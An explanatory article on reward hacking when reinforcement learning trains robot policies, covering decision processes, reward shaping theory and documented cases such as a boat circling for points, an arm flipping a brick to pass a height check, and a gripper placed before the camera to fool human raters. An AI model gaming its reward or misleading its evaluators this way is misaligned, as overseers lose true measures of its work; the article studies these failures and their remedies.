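# Reward hacking when reinforcement learning is added to a robot policy

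## Robot policies, rewards and what counts as reward hacking

A robot policy, now usually a neural network, maps what a robot observes to its next action or short sequence of actions. Engineers commonly train a policy in two stages. First, it learns to copy human demonstrations. Then they add reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task many times, a program gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward. The reward stands in for what the engineers want, which they can rarely measure in full. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the reward through behaviour that does not serve what the engineers want, or that works against it.

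Take a simple household task. A robot arm with a gripper and a camera has to put a cup on a coaster.

### The task as a decision process

Before an algorithm can improve the arm's behaviour, someone has to write the task down in mathematical form. The usual form is the Markov decision process, which Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026), in *OGPO*, set out as a list of six items, (S, A, P₀, P, R, γ):

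- S is the set of states. A state holds everything that bears on what happens next, here the position and speed of the cup, the place of the coaster, the angles of the arm's joints, the weight of the cup and the friction of the table.
- A is the set of actions, such as "move the gripper two centimetres left and keep it closed".
- P₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states, since the cup does not always stand in the same spot.
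- P gives the transitions: P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R is the reward, a number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s.
- γ is the discount, a factor between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay.

The word "Markov" marks an assumption: the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, and earlier history adds nothing. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state until the cup is down or time runs out. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

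G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Training searches for the policy π with the highest average return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received 100 steps later adds about 0.37 to the return, so a quick placement gives a higher return than a slow one.

Projects handle the items in this list differently. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) gives a reward of 1 when an episode ends in success and 0 otherwise. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) omits the discount.

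No robot has access to the full state. The arm has camera images and readings from its joints, and when the gripper blocks the view, a cup on the coaster and a cup beside it can produce the same picture. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes robot learning as decision-making under partial observability, with a hidden state that generates the observations. Much of the literature uses "state" to mean "observation". Patil and colleagues concede in a footnote that this substitution may break the Markov assumption, and Amin and colleagues call it a common simplification. Partial observability also affects the reward. A program can read the cup's exact position from the state in a simulator, but a camera or a person has to supply it on a real table.

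### Training by imitation

The first training stage needs no reward. A person steers the arm by remote control through a few hundred placements while a computer records the robot's observations and the person's commands. Engineers then use supervised learning to train the policy to predict the person's command from the observation, a method called behaviour cloning. The largest such policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes how developers make them by training large vision-language models further on robot recordings. The policy at the end of this stage, before any reinforcement learning, is called the initial policy.

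A policy trained to imitate recordings is weak because the recordings show only situations that a competent person got into. If the policy grips a cup slightly too high, it receives an image unlike any in the data, its next prediction is worse, and the arm drifts further off. Researchers have known about this compounding of errors since Pomerleau's work in 1988. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's own observations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is ten mistakes, whereas independent errors would give 0.1. The paper's remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, has the expert supply the right action for the situations the policy reached, and retrains on the enlarged data. This works but requires more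 expert labour.

With continuous actions such as motor commands, an imitator's error can grow faster than quadratically with the length of the task. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially, even though the physical system itself damps out disturbances. In their simulations, two common practices reduced the error: predicting several actions at once, and using diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random noise in steps.

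Amin and colleagues note that an imitation policy can at best match its demonstrations. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, cite evidence that performance levels off as demonstrations accumulate. Reinforcement learning can overcome both limits because the robot practises in the situations its own errors create.

### Three ways to add reinforcement learning

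The most direct way to add reinforcement learning to a robot policy is to update all the network's weights. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with a diffusion policy of 251.7 million parameters, and each training run took 40 rounds of 126 simulated episodes. Updating all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) cites a requirement of up to about 62.5 gigabytes per graphics processor for one such model, at a batch size of only eight. Amin and colleagues still trained a whole vision-language-action model on outcome labels from real robots, and more than doubled its throughput on some of their hardest tasks, which include making espresso and folding laundry. Engineers who update all the weights often add a KL penalty, a term that penalizes the policy for moving away from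 the initial policy.

A less demanding method freezes the initial policy and trains a second, much smaller network to add a small correction. The frozen policy outputs an action a_base, the second network outputs a_res, and the robot executes a_base + a_res. This "residual" method goes back to Johannink and colleagues in 2019. Ankile and colleagues used it to train a humanoid with two five-fingered hands directly in the real world, with a reward that recorded only success or failure. Because they could cap the size of the correction, the robot stayed close to its demonstrated behaviour while it explored.

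Steering also leaves the policy frozen but changes its input. A diffusion policy starts from random noise. In its deterministic form, each noise vector leads to one particular action in a given situation, so choosing the noise determines the action. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to choose the noise and in some cases raised the success rate from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 real-world episodes.

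According to Patil and colleagues, corrections and steering learn fast when the initial policy already covers good actions, but struggle to find new behaviour. Freezing the policy therefore makes reward hacking harder only when the hack is outside the policy's repertoire. In the drawer-opening task of Luo and colleagues, before any training with a learned reward, the initial policy moved the wrong drawer and failed at the right one in 14.1% of simulated attempts. Steering can produce that kind of behaviour as readily as full retraining can.

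### Proxy reward and intended outcome

The proxy reward is the number that training maximises. The intended outcome is what the designers want the robot to do, and a careful experiment measures it independently of the proxy. If the task is to place a cup on a coaster, the intended outcome might be that the cup is upright, released, resting on the coaster and unbroken, with nothing spilled.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described reward hacking as a solution that "formally maximizes" the objective "but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Their example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot with a reward for an environment free of messes, which might disable its own vision so as to find none. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) speaks more neutrally of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. A third wording, in *A Definition of Catastrophic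 Performance* (2026), compares totals: the agent does well by the proxy and poorly by the true reward. (The formal version, from 2022, asks whether the proxy ever prefers the worse of two policies.)

The choice between these definitions affects which cases count as reward hacking. Luo and colleagues trained their drawer policy against a reward model, a learned network that scores an execution from video and an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but executions that opened the wrong drawer and failed the task also rose, by 10.9 points. When the policy was trained on the simulator's own record of task completion instead, only success rose. The policy trained against the reward model had improved overall, but it had also learned to collect reward for opening the wrong drawer. This is reward hacking under a definition based on behaviour, but not under one that requires overall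 performance to fall.

### Where the gap opens

The reward formula can fail to match what the designers intended, even when the sensors work perfectly and the physics is real. Suppose the designers reward the arm at every step for which the cup is within two centimetres of the coaster, and end the episode when the gripper lets go. Holding the cup just above the coaster until time runs out then yields more reward than putting it down. How much more depends on the discount factor and on the rule for ending the episode.

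Reward hacking can arise from errors in measurement even when the reward formula is correct. For example, a policy may earn 1 if the cup is on the coaster at the end and 0 otherwise. If a camera views the table from a low angle, a cup in front of the coaster can look as if it is on it. The policy then earns 1 for a false positive, a failure that the detector scores as a success. The wrong drawer is a documented case of the same kind, and the cleaning robot that switches off its vision is an extreme one. Some papers, including *Proof-of-Use* (2025), classify interference with the reward channel separately as reward tampering.

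The third place is the simulator in which the policy earns its reward. Here the formula is right and the program reads the cup's position without error, but physics engines only approximate contact. Suppose this one lets a cup that comes down at full speed stop dead, where a real cup would bounce or crack. Slamming gets the simulated cup onto the coaster quickly, and the discount gives quick placements a higher return, so training makes the arm slam. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) compares a learned simulator, which approximates the real world, to a reward model, which approximates the true reward. A policy can exploit the errors of either. A failure caused by an inaccurate simulator counts as reward hacking only if the simulator's error raised the return. A policy that fails on the real table merely because the light there is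 different has not hacked its reward.

*AI Finds A Way* sorts cases into flawed reward signals, which call for a new reward, and environments with bugs or missing limits, which call for changes to the environment. It adds that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and environment together specify the task. For example, the designers could address slamming by correcting the contact physics or by subtracting reward for hard impacts.

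### Failures that are something else

A policy that drops the cup on the floor and scores 0 has failed to learn. Amodei and colleagues distinguish this from having a wrong objective, since the objective may be sound while the training data are too few or the network too weak. Telling reward hacking from a failure to learn requires tracking both the proxy reward and some measure of the intended outcome. In reward hacking, the proxy reward rises while the outcome measure stalls or worsens, whereas both stay low when a policy fails to learn. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends that engineers log real task metrics separately from the training reward.

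A reward can be noisy without being exploitable. If a detector misreads one placement in ten at random, whatever the arm did, a policy that succeeds with probability p scores on average 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, which still rises with p. Training needs more attempts, but the better policy still scores higher on average. A policy can exploit an error only if the error depends on something the policy can do. Luo and colleagues found such an error in their drawer task. Most failures scored low, but wrong-drawer executions scored far above the average attempt, so training could consistently raise the reward by making them more frequent.

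Writers most often confuse reward hacking with goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy learns a wrong goal under a correct reward. Suppose a robot is rewarded for putting a cup on a coaster, and the coaster is on the left side of the table in every training episode. The policy may learn to put the cup on the left, and it earns its rewards by actually getting the cup onto the coaster. If the coaster is then moved to the right, the policy still puts the cup on the left. Scoring this failed execution with the training reward shows which problem occurred, because the score is low under goal misgeneralisation and high under reward hacking. The two can also occur together. In a cube-stacking task from Luo and colleagues, the initial policy chose a cube by its position regardless of colour, and in one arrangement of the cubes the reward model then reinforced stacking the wrong one.

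Reward hacking does not require intent on the robot's part. A standard training rule, the policy gradient, makes each action more or less probable according to the return that followed it. The rule uses the policy's probabilities and the rewards, but not the designers' purpose. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of language models, makes the general point that an imperfect reward and enough optimisation pressure are enough to produce reward hacking, without any strategic deception. The same reasoning applies to robots because it depends on the training procedure, not on anything specific to language. A policy can learn to set the cup in front of the coaster without representing the camera or the detector, as long as cups in that spot scored 1 more often during training than cups elsewhere.

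## Hand-written rewards and the shaping theorem, 1994–2003

In the 1990s, designers wrote rewards by hand, and training often began from random behaviour instead of demonstrations. A random policy may almost never reach a distant goal, so a reward given only at the goal provides very little signal for learning. Designers therefore added small bonuses for partial progress, called reward shaping, but some policies learned to collect the bonuses without finishing the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known failures of this kind to a common cause and identified a form of bonus that avoids them.

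### Creatures evolved for speed

Hand-written scores also caused trouble in artificial evolution. A genetic algorithm gives each candidate a single score, its fitness, at the end of a trial, then copies the best candidates with random changes and tests the copies. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows results from simulations of this kind from 1994, in which creatures built from jointed blocks swim, walk, jump or compete for a cube. Both the bodies and the controllers that moved the joints evolved. A typical run kept the best fifth of 300 creatures in each generation and lasted 50 to 100 generations.

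Sims defined fitness for walking as horizontal speed. A creature can gain speed by toppling over without taking a step, so before measuring, he let each one collapse by running the simulator without friction or muscle force until its centre of mass stopped sinking. For swimming, he used the greatest distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles earned little. He also gave extra weight to speed late in the trial, so that one push at the start would not earn a high score.

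Errors in the simulated physics gave the creatures another way to score. In some runs they grew paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves, which worked because the program did not conserve momentum correctly. Sims warned that evolution would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. He called finding bugs this way a lazy and often amusing method of debugging a simulator. His outtakes include what he calls "unexpected methods of cheating".

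These are anecdotes, but they already include an exploited formula and an exploited simulator. Neither involved a bonus added to speed up learning. The best-known case with such a bonus involves a bicycle.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, as quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem of Ng and colleagues. The agent earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

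The fault can occur with just two places, one far from the goal and one near it. If moving from far to near gives a reward of +1, moving back gives 0, and there is no discount (γ = 1), a policy that shuttles between them collects 1 per lap for as long as the episode lasts. If moving back gives −1 instead, the total reward per lap is 1 − 1 = 0.

Klassen's own example includes a base reward, which is the reward for the task before any bonus is added. Four places lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward move along the row raises that move's reward to 2, while a move back still has a reward of −1. A detour of one step forward and one step back therefore adds 1 to the return, and a hundred detours add as much as the final move to the goal. The policy can still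 go to the goal afterwards, so another detour would always raise the return.

Designers might give a soccer robot a bonus for touching the ball because possession helps win matches. The robot could then earn more reward by staying beside the ball and tapping it repeatedly than by taking a shot.

### Bonuses that cancel

The remedy assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the following bonus on top of the base reward:

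F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the two-place example, with γ = 1, Φ = 0 at the far place and Φ = 1 at the near place, the shaping reward is +1 for approaching, −1 for retreating and 0 in total for a lap.

According to the theorem, a policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The simplest proof adds up the bonuses over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

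[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. The γ²Φ(s₂) terms in the second and third brackets cancel too, and so on down the line. After T steps only the two ends of the sum remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, and if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount. If two policies had returns of 10 and 8 and the starting state has a potential of 3, their new returns are 7 and 5, and the better policy still leads by 2. As Klassen points out, the bonus therefore preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

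The γ in the formula has to match the discount used in training. Suppose that in the two-place example a policy starts at the far place, γ is 0.99, and the designer mistakenly gives a bonus of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Staying far away earns no bonus, shuttling forever earns a discounted total of about 0.5, and moving near and staying there earns 1, so the bonus favours some policies over others. With the correct formula, all three policies earn a discounted total of zero. Moving near and staying there earns 0.99 on arrival and loses 0.01 at every later step, which adds up to zero after discounting.

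### When other bonuses change the best policy

Ng and colleagues also showed that any added bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environment. Without a discount, the bonuses around any closed loop of states must sum to zero to leave the best policy unchanged, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). The slides add that a generalisation of this rule is both sufficient and necessary.

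If the bonuses around every loop sum to zero, the total bonus between two states is the same by every route. A designer can then pick a reference state and define Φ(s) as the total bonus on the way from there to s, which puts the bonus in potential form. If the bonuses around some loop sum to more than zero, one can construct a base reward that makes going round the loop slightly worse than the alternative, and the bonus then reverses the choice. If they sum to less than zero, the policy may avoid a circuit that was worth making, such as a patrol.

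The converse guarantees a problem in some environment, but not necessarily the designer's. The bicycle's bonus might do no harm on a one-way track, where the rider could not turn back to earn it again. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of one particular task. A designer who knows exactly how the environment responds therefore has more freedom than the potential formula allows. Partial knowledge of the dynamics gives less freedom. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential shaping is still the only safe additive bonus even when the guarantee has to cover a much smaller set of dynamics.

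### Episodes that end

Most robot tasks do end, and then the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not shrink to zero. Its value depends on where and when the episode ends, which the policy can influence. To restore the guarantee, the potential must be zero at the end of the episode, a condition that *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) examines.

Suppose an arm has to move a cup from a table to a coaster on the same table, with a shelf above. The base reward is 1 for leaving the cup on the coaster and 0 otherwise. The episode ends when the gripper lets go, and rewards are not discounted. Because the arm has to lift the cup first, the designers base the potential on height, with 0 at table level and 2 at shelf level. Placing the cup on the coaster earns 1, since the bonus for lifting and the penalty for lowering cancel. Leaving it on the shelf earns no base reward but keeps the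 bonus of 2, so the best policy is to leave it there. If the designers instead set the potential to zero at the end of every episode, whatever the cup's height, the last step on the shelf subtracts that 2. Placing the cup on the coaster then earns 1 and leaving it on the shelf earns 0, as intended.

In Klassen's row of places, the potential at the goal is 9, but the shaping still works. There is no discount and every episode ends at the goal, so the shaping adds the same 9 to every policy's total reward.

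Adding a constant bonus at every step can change the best policy when episodes end. In a task that never ends, a bonus of 0.01 per step raises every policy's return by the same amount, 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.99. In a task with episodes, the bonus adds more to long episodes than to short ones, so a policy can sometimes collect more reward by hovering near a goal than by reaching it.

### Shaping as a set of starting guesses

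Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a potential acts like a set of initial guesses about how good each state is. Many reinforcement learning algorithms maintain Q-values, where Q(s, a) is an estimate of the return after taking action a in state s. One of them, Q-learning, updates the estimate after every move. If the move earns r and leads to s′, the algorithm changes Q(s, a) by a fixed fraction of this error:

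r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Wiewiora compared two learners. The first starts with a table of values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping bonus. The second starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no bonus. For the first learner, the bonus adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the error. For the second, the Φ in the starting values adds γΦ(s′) through the maximum and subtracts Φ(s) through the last term. The two errors are equal, so the same experience changes both tables by the same amounts.

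The second learner's values remain higher by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action in a given state, so it doesn't change which action has the highest value. The common exploration rules also depend only on differences between Q-values, so both learners choose each action with the same probability. Wiewiora concluded that designers with a discrete set of states should set the starting values and leave the reward unchanged. He thought shaping might still help when states are continuous.

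In the same year, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state, a result that *Calculus on MDPs* rederives by another method. The bonuses then sum to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which varies with the policy's first action. To keep the guarantee, the learner must add the potential back to its Q-values when it chooses an action.

A good potential approximates the best return available from each state. Klassen notes that if the match were perfect, the best return after shaping would be zero everywhere and learning would be easy. His lecture describes a grid in which each move has a reward of −1 and succeeds with probability 0.8, going in a random direction otherwise. A reasonable potential there is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the remaining return. A second grid has four numbered flags to collect in order before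 the goal, making five subgoals. With n subgoals complete and an estimate of t steps to the goal, the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) suggests minus the distance to the target object as a potential for a robot arm.

A poor potential can slow training badly. Wiewiora warns that when the starting values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the size of the state and action space to first find the goal. In deterministic environments, optimistic values reduce this to polynomial time. The theorem holds in both cases because it concerns the best policy, but a training run of limited length may never find that policy.

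### The base reward and the intention

The theorem relates the shaped reward only to the base reward, not to what the designers intended. Suppose the robot receives the base reward for the false positive described earlier, a cup set down in front of the coaster. If putting the cup there is the best policy before shaping, it is also the best policy afterwards, and a well-chosen potential may only help training find it sooner. Shaping would not have helped with the toppling creatures either, because the fitness measure itself rewarded falling. Shaping suits cases like the bicycle, where the designers wanted the bicycle to reach the goal and the fault was in the bonus.

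Designers also have to decide which part of a reward is the base. Suppose the reward for the cup task has terms for approaching the cup, gripping it and placing it on the coaster. If placement is the base reward, the designers can rewrite the other two terms as potentials. If they treat the sum of all three as the base, the theorem preserves whatever policy maximises that sum, even if that policy repeatedly grips and releases the cup.

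The guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong, because the cancellation works for any numbers. For example, if a camera estimates how close the cup is to the coaster, the arm might learn to raise the estimate by blocking the view. The arm earns a bonus when the estimate rises but loses it when the estimate falls, or at the latest when the episode ends and the potential goes to zero. The same would hold for the progress scores that vision models now produce, if engineers use them as potentials. If they use the scores as the base reward instead, the arm keeps what it gains by blocking the camera.

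## Exploited rewards, cameras and physics engines in deep reinforcement learning, 2016–2020

A typical run of Sims's virtual creatures tested at most about 30,000 candidates. By 2016, deep reinforcement learning had made much larger searches routine. Policies were now neural networks with many adjustable weights, trained in simulators that ran faster than real time. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated one-legged robot learned a backflip from about 70 hours of practice, while a person spent less than an hour judging its attempts.

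Robot policies also became less restricted. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) explain in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* that researchers working with real robots had often limited them to hand-designed movement patterns, such as splines, which have few parameters to learn. This restricted what the robots could do, but it probably also prevented many exploits. For example, an arm that can only follow smooth reaching curves is unlikely to discover how to flip a brick.

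A better algorithm can make a flawed reward more harmful. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from what the designers intended, while a poorer one misses it and stays closer to their intention. Amodei and colleagues had predicted in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that reward hacking would increase as agents and their environments grew more complex. They treated it as one of five practical research problems behind accidents in machine learning, and warned that a robot usually has to judge its own success through imperfect sensors.

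### A boat race and a brick

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant racing well. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

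The exploit works because the targets reappear. Suppose a full course has 50 targets worth 10 points each, so finishing it earns 500 points. If three of the targets reappear every ten seconds, a boat that circles among them earns 30 points per circle and passes 500 on the seventeenth circle. If the targets did not reappear, circling would earn only 30 points.

Krakovna and colleagues class the points as a shaping reward that is not potential-based. The designers could not have fixed this reward by applying the theorem of Ng and colleagues directly, because it had no separate term for finishing that could serve as the base reward. They would have had to add one first, and could then have used the number of different targets hit so far as a potential, which does not rise when the boat hits the same target again.

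*AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such cases, concludes that designers cannot judge a reward without studying the whole environment. With a different layout or no lagoon, the agent would probably not have circled. The collection includes a closely similar case from the video game StarCraft II, where researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units regrow their shields, and the agents learned to let the shields recover and then shoot those units again.

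OpenAI proposed learning from demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race. A later case from Minecraft, also in *AI Finds A Way*, partly supports this idea. OpenAI researchers trained a policy on recordings of human play and then improved it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for obtaining certain items. A player who clicks on a recipe and quickly closes the inventory can make an item appear there without crafting it. The item is useless, but the reward program counted it, and the policy learned the trick despite its human training data. The trick did not appear when the researchers started from a version trained only on the first few minutes of games, in which people consistently craft basic tools. They suspected that this version had a stronger tendency to craft properly. If so, demonstrations protect best against an exploit when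 they cover the skill that the exploit replaces.

Popov and colleagues found several exploits while designing a reward for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. It learned nothing when rewarded only for stacked bricks, so the researchers added smaller rewards for earlier stages. Under the published reward, the arm earns 0.125 at each step for being close to the brick, 0.25 once the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked.

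The designers reasoned that the brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it. But in an early version, the program measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its underside. The arm flipped the brick over, raising the underside above the threshold, and earned the grasping reward without grasping anything. The reward for passing the threshold was fixed, so lifting the brick higher would have earned nothing extra.

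The flip earned less than stacking would have, unlike the boat's circles, which were the best policy available. With the published values and no discount, an arm that reaches the 0.25 level at step 30 and stays there collects 120 × 0.25 = 30. An arm that has the bricks stacked from step 75 onwards collects 75 from stacking alone. But the flip was much easier to find by trial and error, and once it earned reward, training reinforced it. Checking that the intended behaviour has the highest return is therefore not enough to rule out reward hacking.

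In another early version, the arm held the brick but did not stack it. The grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began, so each tentative move towards stacking lowered the arm's return. The published reward includes a term that rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approaches its place on the other brick.

Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without the smaller rewards by starting episodes at random points along the successful runs of an already trained policy, sometimes with the brick nearly in place. With a reward only for stacked bricks, the arm learned the whole task within a million steps. This method removes the reward terms that the arm had exploited, but it requires a demonstrator or policy that can already do the task.

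### A gripper in front of the camera

Some goals are easier to recognise than to write as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on human judgements instead. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to assign a reward to each moment so that the totals explain the person's choices. If R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards of clips A and B, then the probability that the person prefers A is

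exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If the two clips have equal totals, the probability is 0.5, and if clip A's total is higher by 2, it is about 0.88. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, while a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to raise the predicted reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the method to nearly match training on the true reward. The backflip took about 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand for the same movement, and it produced a less elegant flip.

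In a grasping task, the robot put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The raters saw the scene from a single viewpoint and had little to help them judge the distance between the gripper and the object. They preferred the clips that looked like a grasp, the reward model learned to score that appearance highly, and the policy learned to produce it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

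To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues' model assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.88 above to about 0.84. But the mistake about the gripper depended on where the robot put it, so the policy could exploit the mistake. More comparisons from the same camera would have repeated the mistake.

A learned reward can also fail when the judgements are correct. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, using the true game score to generate the answers. In the table-tennis game Pong, the reward model was therefore trained only on a beginner's play. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helps with this problem because they cover the policy's current behaviour. In the case of the misplaced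 gripper, the people judging the robot needed a better view of the scene instead.

### Exploited physics

*AI Finds A Way* recounts hide-and-seek experiments by Baker and colleagues (2020) in which the reward was sound. Two teams of simulated agents played in a space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them. In an early version, the playing area had no boundary, and the hiders won every game by picking up a wall and running away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

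The teams then developed the kinds of strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways with boxes and climbing over walls with ramps. Later, the seekers learned to climb from a ramp onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not on the ground, so a seeker on top of a box could move the box across the floor. The hiders found an error in the contact physics. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall, and the seekers could no longer use it.

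Some surprising movements don't depend on errors in the simulated physics. A 2018 collection of surprises in artificial evolution by Lehman and colleagues includes a six-legged robot that turned upside down and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground. A real robot might be able to do this too. The designers had assumed that walking involves feet but had not specified this.

The rule for ending an episode can contain a similar hidden assumption. Simulated walking tasks usually stop when the robot's torso drops too low, to save computing time. When Batra and colleagues (2024) removed this rule to look for unusual gaits, their humanoid fell over at once and learned to glide on its hips.

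A 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, also in *AI Finds A Way*, suggests that such problems can occur on real hardware too, where there is no simulator to exploit. They used artificial evolution to configure a physical circuit to generate a steady signal at 25 kilohertz. The score also gave credit for any measurable output, to give the search a starting point. Some of the resulting circuits generated no steady signal of their own. Instead, the tracks of the circuit board acted as an antenna, and the circuits amplified radio waves from nearby computers, which were stable enough to score well during the 2-millisecond measurement. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases stem from false assumptions about the environment, and designers make those about the real world as well.

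### Randomising the physics

Engineers often prepare a simulated policy for a real robot by varying the physics during training. Each episode uses slightly different values for properties such as friction, mass and motor delay. They do this mainly because they do not know the real values exactly, but it can also remove some exploits.

Training then maximises the average return over all the settings. Suppose careful behaviour earns V in every setting, while an exploit earns B in a fraction p of them and nothing in the rest. The exploit has the higher average only if

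pB > V

A robot arm may learn to slam a cup onto a coaster because the simulated cup stops instantly on contact. If slamming earns a reward of 1 and careful placement earns 0.9, training in that one simulator favours slamming. If the cup stops this way in only one of twenty settings and slamming earns nothing in the others, slamming earns 0.05 on average, while careful placement still earns 0.9.

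An exploit in the reward formula works in every setting, so p is 1 and randomisation does not help. The boat collects reward from reappearing targets whatever the density of the water, and the flipped brick would have passed the height threshold with more or less friction. The gripper would have fooled the raters at any weight, but varying the camera position might have exposed the trick, because the gap hidden behind the gripper from one angle is visible from another.

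Randomisation also doesn't stop agents from exploiting physics errors that do not depend on the values it varies. Agents that can push themselves along without touching the ground can do so at any friction or mass. To remove box surfing through randomisation, the designers would have had to vary the rule for applying forces, and if they had suspected that rule, they could have corrected it.

Training can favor an exploit that works only in a particular setting if its return is high enough. If a numerical error gives a return of 100 in one setting out of twenty, the average is 5, well above the 0.9 from careful placement. A policy that can detect the setting can also use the exploit selectively. For example, its first contact with the cup might reveal how hard the simulated objects bounce. If it slams the cup only when the cup will stop without bouncing, and places it carefully otherwise,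 its average return is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.905, slightly more than from always placing it carefully. These figures are calculated from the way training averages returns and are not experimental results.

Heavy randomisation also makes policies overly cautious, according to *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on humanoid robots. Many teams have therefore moved to system identification, in which they measure the real robot's properties and tune one simulator to match. This corrects errors in the properties they measure, but training again uses a single setting, so any remaining error is present in every episode and a policy can rely on it.

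Morgenstein and colleagues first trained a walking policy in a simplified simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits. They then trained a second policy to imitate the resulting movements in a simulator that engineers had checked against the real robot. They did this to make learning easier, but the second stage may also filter out exploits, since a movement that depends on an error in the first simulator will be hard to reproduce in the second unless both share that error.

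### A score the agent cannot see

Researchers often discovered these exploits by watching the agent. In another StarCraft experiment from *AI Finds A Way*, the rewards rose steadily and the team thought training was going well. When they watched the units, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the area that the agents controlled. The game's built-in program then took over and fought the battle competently.

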